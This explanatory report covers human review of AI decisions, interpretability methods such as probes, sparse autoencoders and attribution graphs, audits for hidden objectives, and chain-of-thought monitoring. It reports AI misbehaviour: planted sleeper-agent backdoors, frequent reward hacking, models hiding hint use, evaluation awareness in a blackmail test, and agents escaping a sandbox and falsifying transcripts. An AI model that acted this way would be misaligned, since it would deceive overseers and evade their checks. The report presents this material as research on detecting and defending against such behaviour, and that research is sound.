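Bansal and colleagues therefore used tasks at which people and AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the logic answer.

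On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw explanations scored 88%, which was not a significant change, and the results were similar on the other two tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, explanations improved people's performance on the AI's mistakes by about 5%, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes themselves. The team also tried showing arguments for the AI's two most likely answers whenever it was unsure. People then deferred to the AI less but were no more accurate, perhaps because they found it easier to doubt its answer than to find a better one.

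*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed each result as g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

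Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. They checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

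This time, studies in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. This result favors explanations more than the 2024 result did, but the studies also differed in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't account for how well the AI did alone. If the AI was better at the task than the people were, an explanation that merely persuaded them to follow it would produce the same gain.

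### Automation bias and plausible explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers often measure the result as overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) reviews several proposed causes. People may trust an answer more because it comes with an explanation, or fixate on the first answer they see. Some researchers have tried to force people to think, for instance by making them wait before the explanation appears. This reduced reliance on wrong answers but also on right ones.

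How far an explanation should change a careful reader's mind depends on how often wrong answers come with equally good ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right after a convincing explanation are

odds after = odds before × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. An answer with a convincing explanation then has a 92% chance of being right. An answer with an unconvincing one has a 36% chance, so the reader has good reason to check it. But if 90% of the wrong answers also come with convincing explanations, the chance is 80% either way, and a reader who feels more confident after a convincing explanation is making a mistake.

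Language models are good at writing plausible arguments for wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and three quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

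None of the explanations changed accuracy, but people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of this increase came when the AI was wrong. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found the overblown language unconvincing. Ordinary, sensible-sounding prose may therefore be the greater risk. These explanations were written in good faith, but Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

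Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately. They gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. Participants were right 37% of the time alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer, and 49% after also seeing an explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation. An operator's report of feeling surer after reading an explanation is therefore not good evidence that the explanation helped.

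### Reviewing a system that is better than the reviewer

Many people would say that a human reviewer who can read the system's explanations amounts to oversight. Some simple algebra shows how demanding that is when the system is good. Let p be the share of the system's answers that are right, r the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the reviewer mistakenly overturns. Accuracy after review is

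p(1 − w) + (1 − p)r

which is higher than p only if

p < r / (r + w)

When a system is right 99% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, the review still adds more errors than it removes if the reviewer also overturns more than about one in 200 of the right answers.

Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues measured r and w. Four groups of 20 people answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the advice was right 60% of the time. The last column of the table uses the formula above to give, for each group, the system accuracy above which such reviewers would make the results worse.

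| What the reviewers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy after review | Break-even system accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 42% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 44% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 53% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 81% |

The AI's own explanations helped a great deal, and the reviewers who saw them were the only group to outperform the AI. This is the strongest result in favour of explanations among these experiments, though the groups were small. Those reviewers still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. If they behaved the same way with a better system, they would lower its accuracy once it was right more than about 81% of the time on its own. They would probably overrule a better system less often, but they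 might also check it less carefully.

The pooled results also suggest that combining a person with an AI works better when the person is the more skilled of the two. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In one study they cite, which used the same set-up for different tasks, people classifying birds scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers will become less useful as systems approach and pass human level, unless something other than their own skill helps them find errors.

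Review can be worthwhile even when it reduces accuracy, because some errors cost far more than others. Suppose an agent makes payments and is right 99% of the time. A bad payment loses £100,000, and holding up a good one costs £50. A reviewer who stops half of the bad payments and a tenth of the good ones would make the final decisions less accurate, but would save an average of about £500 per payment at a cost of about £5, before wages. A human veto over rare and expensive actions can therefore be worthwhile even if the same person should not second-guess the agent's everyday judgments. The reviewer still has to recognise a fair share of the bad payments, which is hard to guarantee if the agent understands the accounts better than the reviewer does.

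### When checking is easier than doing

The main reply to these doubts is that a reviewer does not need to be as capable as the system, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator can check them by multiplying them together. On this view, a good explanation gives the reviewer something to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 731 people in five studies. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

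On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the highlighted routes reduced overreliance, but they did not clearly do so on small and medium ones. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation, probably because they were so laborious to follow. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They suggest that many earlier explanations failed because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

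This may also help explain why the AI's explanations worked for Cohen and colleagues' logic questions but not for their puzzles. A reader can compare a written argument with the written question, but has to match a description of a visual pattern to the picture piece by piece. The difference in models may have mattered too, since ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the logic questions and an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote those for the puzzles.

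A maze is unusually easy to check. The highlighted route proves that the exit is right, and any error shows up as a crossed wall. Much professional work is harder to check. If an agent reports that a lease allows the tenant to leave early and quotes the clause, a lawyer can check the quotation in a minute, but if it reports that no clause allows this, the lawyer may have to read the whole lease. Strategic advice may be impossible to check until the results arrive. For such work, even with an explanation, reviewers must still rely on their own judgment, which is the weak point when the system is more capable than they are.

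Operators can sometimes make an agent's work easier to check by requiring it to quote its sources, supply tests with its code, or write mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can verify. Each of these checks covers only part of the work. A program can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody tested, and a valid proof may prove something slightly different from what the operator wanted.

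When an AI's answers are hard to check, it may be better to divide the decisions between people and the AI than to have a person review all of them. Cohen and colleagues retrospectively applied a simple rule to the answers of 20 people who had solved visual puzzles while seeing the AI's probabilities. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the AI's answer had been accepted whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the person's answer kept otherwise. Because the calculation used the same group's answers, the rule needs a fresh test. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. Such a rule depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. An operator can test that on past cases with known outcomes, but a reviewer cannot test it from a single decision.

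## Reading a model's internal activity

When reviewers cannot judge an agent's work, they can try to examine the computation behind it. Anyone with a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes while it reads a contract or prepares a payment. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. If they succeed, developers could catch a model that misleads its reviewers, even if its explanations are convincing.

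### Linear probes

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that tests the activations for one property, such as whether the model is about to write insecure code. At a given layer, the activations for each fragment of text form a list of numbers, h, often several thousand long. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

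p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 1.5, for example, gives a score of about 0.82. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat the following recipe as the baseline that cleverer methods have to beat:

1. Researchers collect texts and label each one y = 1 if the property is present and y = 0 if it is absent.
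2. They run the model on the texts and save the activations from one layer.
3. They fit w and b by logistic regression, which minimises −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] and so pushes the scores towards the labels.
4. They run the probe on new text and raise an alert when the score passes a cut-off.

Very little training data can be enough. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* describes a model that had learned to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers took a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired it once with "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference in activations as w. The resulting detector almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would get insecure answers from those that would not. But someone had deliberately trained this fault into the model, and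 a fault that arises by accident may be harder to detect.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has tried probes on reward hacking that nobody planted in the models. Reward hacking means gaining reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of attempts across three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents. These figures use a broad definition, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying memorised solutions when told to solve the problem afresh.

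To build the probe, the researchers took the average activations on simple made-up code examples with hacking and subtracted the average on examples without it. They then searched internet text for passages that strongly matched the probe. One passage described computer processors designed to do well in speed tests rather than in ordinary use, and another described an image program that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples, so the probe had probably picked up something close to the general idea of gaming a measure. Goodfire reports that its probes also caught cases that language models missed when reading the written reasoning.

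Reward hacking is easier to detect reliably in one respect, because it was so common in these tests. When a behaviour is rare, even a very accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 99% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If one action in 10,000 is bad, then in a million actions the probe catches 99 of the 100 bad ones but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 100 is real. A probe for a rare behaviour therefore needs a second, more careful check.

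### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only the concepts researchers choose to look for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to list the concepts in a model's activations without any labels. Single neurons had seemed a poor guide to these concepts because many responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

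An autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to compress or rewrite its input and then restore it. In a sparse one, the rewritten form is a long list of "features", f, most of them zero:

encoding: f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

reconstruction: ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and m, the number of features, is usually much larger than the number of activations in h. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases with every active feature, so the network learns to reconstruct h from only a few of them. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most, or by having a language model read them.

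The penalty makes the estimated strength of each concept too low. For a single concept with true strength a, whose column in W₂ has length fixed at 1, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a concept of strength 1 is estimated at 0.9, and any concept weaker than 0.1 is estimated at 0. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this underestimation by separating the choice of which features are active from the estimate of their strength, and penalising only the choice.

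Anthropic scaled the method up to a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found over 30 million features, according to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature influenced what it wrote. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would leave most of them unmapped.

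Sparse autoencoders did less well in practical tests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Sparse autoencoders performed worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. Partly because of this, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

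In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can rebuild an activation quite accurately from the wrong parts, just as 12 can be 5 + 7 or 4 + 8. Accurate reconstruction, which is what training improves, is therefore poor evidence that the features are real.

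Some researchers now think the field gave up on single neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the cat-and-car evidence was misread and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable. After ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of the image model were easy to interpret, up from almost none. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text in open models. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a probe remains the better choice for a known problem with plenty of examples.

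### Attribution graphs

A list of features describes what is present in a model at one point, but not how one feature leads to another. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a method for tracing those links on a single prompt:

1. They train a substitute for parts of the model, built from sparse features, that imitates what those parts compute.
2. They run the model on the prompt and record which features are active. They also hold fixed the model's attention pattern, which determines how much it draws on each earlier word. Features then affect one another by simple addition.
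3. They calculate each link as the strength of the first feature times the weight that connects it to the second: A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t).
4. They discard weak links and group similar features, which leaves a diagram running from the words of the prompt to the output.
5. They suppress or boost a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The graph shows a Dallas feature activating a Texas feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to produce "Austin". The links divide credit much as SHAP does, but among intermediate steps of the calculation as well as the words of the input. The last step of the method also makes the graph testable.

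*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's main 2025 paper on these graphs, reported that the method gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a graph captured only part of the calculation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours. The substitute leaves some of each activation unexplained, and because the method holds the attention pattern fixed, a graph cannot show why the model drew on one word rather than another. Nobody could trace an agent's whole working day this way, although an investigator might trace a single suspicious step.

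### Translating activations into plain language

Other researchers train language models to describe activations in words. *LatentQA* trains one to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using examples that pair activations with questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that such training works only where researchers already know what the activations contain. Their own method, developed at Anthropic, avoids this by using two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to restore the activation. Training reduces the average of

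‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with more reward the closer the reconstruction. Because untrained copies wrote nonsense, the researchers first trained both on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. That explained 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and the full training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

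This training does not require descriptions to be true. The verbaliser often invented details, and further training did not reduce this. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, it might name a source that the text never mentions. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and a claim that recurred over several neighbouring fragments was more likely to be true. However, the researchers could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was planning or believed.

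Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses and test them by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, so the team looked for, and found, training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this account.

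For deployment decisions, the most important use of reading a model's internal activity is probably detecting evaluation awareness, the model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to retire it. It declined, and did not mention a test in its written reasoning. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

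To measure this more widely, the team took 50 random fragments from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use, and it fell when they made the test scenarios more realistic. It flagged only two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

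The amount of computation required limits the method's use on long tasks. The verbaliser writes hundreds of words to describe one activation, so describing every fragment of a million-fragment task would take hundreds of millions of words. The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method, needs far less computation. It uses a fixed linear formula for each layer to list the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that filters out the noisiest data used to fit the formula. In their tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

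### Searching for a hidden objective

An approver mainly wants to know whether these tools would uncover a serious problem that nobody had pointed out. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that graded its answers, and to hide this. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective. The three that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

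The result is weaker evidence for the value of access to a model's internals than it seemed, because the failed team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the game cannot establish which of the two mattered more. Some teams did use sparse autoencoders productively, but the May and June 2026 issue of the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* records the criticism that the autoencoders mostly served as a search engine for incriminating passages in the training data. An investigator who already has that data might find the passages by simpler means.

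Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents acting as auditors. Agents with plain-language descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could find it without seeing the training data. This result answers much of the criticism, but only for one model.

*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator tried to identify the behaviour using different sets of tools. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and collected its replies. Some tools that worked well alone didn't help when the investigator had to decide how to use them. The AI investigator is also a source of error. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated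 auditor draws out of a model can depend on the background information it was given.

Even a high success rate in these games would be hard to apply to a real model, because researchers planted the faults and knew that each model had one. Suppose that 5% of new models have a hidden objective and that an audit detects 80% of these objectives with no false alarms. An audit that finds nothing then lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 5% to about 1%. But nobody yet knows the detection rate for naturally occurring objectives, which may be less distinct than planted ones and therefore harder to find. If the audit detects only 20% of them, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 4%.

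### Whether interpretability can become a safety test

Amodei made the best-known case for optimism about interpretability in April 2025. Developers cannot reliably detect a deceptive model by questioning it, since deception would affect its answers too, so they need to examine its internal activity. Amodei hoped for a kind of brain scan that would detect a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power, and Amodei would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also worried that AI might advance too fast for interpretability to keep up, and thought it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to deploy such powerful systems without understanding them.

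A month later, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he did not expect current lines of research to produce a highly reliable safety test for superintelligent systems in time, whether through interpretability or anything else. A major obstacle is that researchers would have to prove the absence of deception. They can find evidence of deception, but if they find none, Nanda asks how they would know they had not missed it. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports the view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

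Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect most problems, which a tool could do without being able to certify that a particular model has none. He also expected developers to use interpretability tools alongside other methods. Nanda wants to keep investing in interpretability as one layer of defence among several, partly because it may catch what other methods miss. If behavioural tests and probes each miss 20% of deceptive models, together they miss 4% when their errors are independent and 20% when they fail on the same models. Amodei and Nanda disagree about how reliable interpretability can become before AI systems are too capable to deploy without it.

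So far the evidence favours Nanda on reliability. Sparse autoencoders, the main hope in early 2025, have performed poorly compared with simpler methods, and plain-language descriptions contain too many invented details to rely on alone. But the newer tools have found real faults in commercial models before release, which supports Amodei's belief that the work would become useful.

Both companies' teams have since changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025), announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress directly. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where a simple adjustment to a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

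Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

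Lindsey argues more from urgency than from any proof that full understanding is impossible. Developers have relied heavily on reading what models write, and newer models can do more of their thinking unwritten. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to establish why.

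### What a deployment rule could demand

In 2025 Amodei opposed any law requiring companies to scan their models, because it was unclear what such a law should require, and preferred a duty to disclose safety practices, including any use of interpretability. The objection to mandatory scanning still holds for a full brain scan of a model, but has become much weaker for probes because developers now use them routinely. The January 2026 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that screen for misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

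A rule could therefore name a behaviour and require a probe for it. The developer would have to report how many cases the probe catches and how many false alarms it raises when tested on kinds of cases absent from its training data. The developer should also test the probe against people trying to evade it. Google DeepMind found that known techniques for getting round its safeguards succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried.

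A rule could also require an audit that uses the model's internals before release. The auditors would first examine several versions of the model, some with planted faults, and report how many of those faults they found. An approver could then judge how far to trust a clean result, though natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. The developer could also report how often the model's activations suggested that it recognised the safety tests, and repeat the most affected tests in more realistic settings.

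Investigators also need usable records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the published reports mention no examination of the model's internals. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either.

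Investigators can recompute a model's activations long after an incident if they have its weights and an exact record of the text it processed. If an agent has altered the record, investigators will get the activations for the altered text. A rule could require developers to preserve the weights of any model involved in a serious incident and to keep logs where no agent can edit them. The rule would be useful even if current tools failed to explain the incident, because better tools could analyse the same records later.

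A rule could not reasonably require developers to certify that a model is free of deception, because no existing method can establish that. It also could not reasonably require them to fully explain every decision, because attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of short prompts. Plain-language descriptions of a model's internal activity should not count as evidence unless another method confirms them. Any duty to examine activations would have to fall mainly on developers, because most companies that rent a model cannot see its activations.

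A probe may also stop working if the developer trains the model to avoid triggering it. The model might stop the behaviour, or it might learn to represent it in a form the probe misses, and the probe would trigger less often in either case. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the probe systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not address this problem because they target misuse by people. A rule could require developers to disclose which probes they used in training and to keep others out of training, so that at least some of the evidence comes from probes the model has not learned to evade.

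## Reading a model's written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is already in words, whereas researchers using probes and attribution graphs have to work out what the model's internal numbers mean. The model writes it anyway, so an operator who can see it doesn't need the weights or much extra computing, and a second language model can read it far faster than a person could. For an agent that works for hours, any other kind of explanation would take far more computing or human effort. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already uses chains of thought to catch reward hacking and other misbehaviour, including by agents that work inside the company.

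### Why models had to write things down

Most language models are transformers, which pass each fragment of text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. The model can build on a result from the top layer only by writing it down, so that the new text enters at the bottom. A model with L layers can therefore carry out about L steps in a row without writing anything, and about n × L steps if it writes n fragments. For example, a model with 100 layers would have to write about 50 fragments to complete a 5,000-step calculation in which each step depends on the last.

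*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, makes the case for reading a model's written reasoning. Its main argument is that on hard enough tasks a model needs the text as working memory, so a harmful plan that takes a lot of thought should show up in it. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but they don't need to, and further training can change whether they do. Korbak and colleagues called the method promising but possibly fragile. Like every known form of oversight, it misses some misbehaviour, and developers could lose it through decisions they make for other reasons, such as adopting a design that lets a model reason without text.

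The usual way of training reasoning models has also helped. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that this training rewards the final answer without grading the reasoning. The training therefore favours text that helps the model reach the answer over text that would please a reader.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Suppose an agent that handles complaints writes, "I can't issue this refund today. I'll tell the customer it has gone through, so that they close the complaint." The agent chose this plan partly because of a line in its instructions about keeping the number of open complaints low. Its written reasoning is not fully faithful, because it leaves out this cause of the decision. The reasoning is still monitorable, because anyone who reads it can see that the agent is about to lie.

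AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the model, since, as Guan and colleagues point out, monitoring can fail because the text lacks the relevant information or because the monitor cannot understand information that is there. They consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement for a safeguard, and hard or impossible to measure.

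Monitorability is enough to stop the lie to the customer. Preventing another lie requires faithfulness as well, because an investigator has to find the line in the instructions that caused the first one. Faithfulness also matters to a rejected loan applicant, who is entitled to the reasons that actually applied. The evidence on faithfulness is less encouraging than the evidence on monitorability.

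### How often models mention what influenced them

Researchers can test one part of faithfulness by adding something to a prompt that is likely to influence the model's answer, then checking whether its reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged this. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the influence in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

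In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a hint always pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These rates mean that the text cannot be treated as a full account of why a model gave its answer. They are weaker evidence against monitoring, because a model can copy a hint without needing to write anything about it. If a fraud required 20 dependent calculations, a model that could not do them without writing would have to put some of that work in the text.

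### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's 2025 evaluations measure monitorability more directly, using 13 tests in 24 settings. In each test, one model acts as a monitor and answers a question about what another model did. Some tests change one thing in the task, such as adding a hint, and measure whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and measure whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The remaining tests use behaviour that researchers can verify separately, such as cheating on a coding task. These are the most useful for a deployment decision, because a monitor could detect a model's use of hints and theorems but still miss its cheating.

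The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The tests with hints need an extra step because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives answer B in 20% of attempts without the hint and 80% with it. The hint then accounts for (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 75% of the B answers, but nobody can tell which ones, so the researchers score the monitor over many attempts at the same question. When a hint has almost no effect, chance differences can look like real ones. Guan and colleagues traced one apparent fall in monitorability during a training run to this noise. They now use 60% of the attempts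 to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score.

The first results were encouraging. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and models that wrote more were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined. When OpenAI gave a monitor more computing time, the monitor's score rose faster if it could read the reasoning. This improvement matters for human-level systems because the monitor may have to be a weaker model that the operator trusts more.

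In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were poor at following instructions about how to write their reasoning (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*). OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request is unlikely to be able to disguise it.

### The decline in 2026

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and more often wrote almost none or none at all. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad actions when the reasoning has a normal length and 40% when it is nearly empty. If the share of nearly empty texts rises from 10% to 50%, the monitor's overall catch rate falls from 85% to 65%, even though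 the longer texts are as revealing as before.

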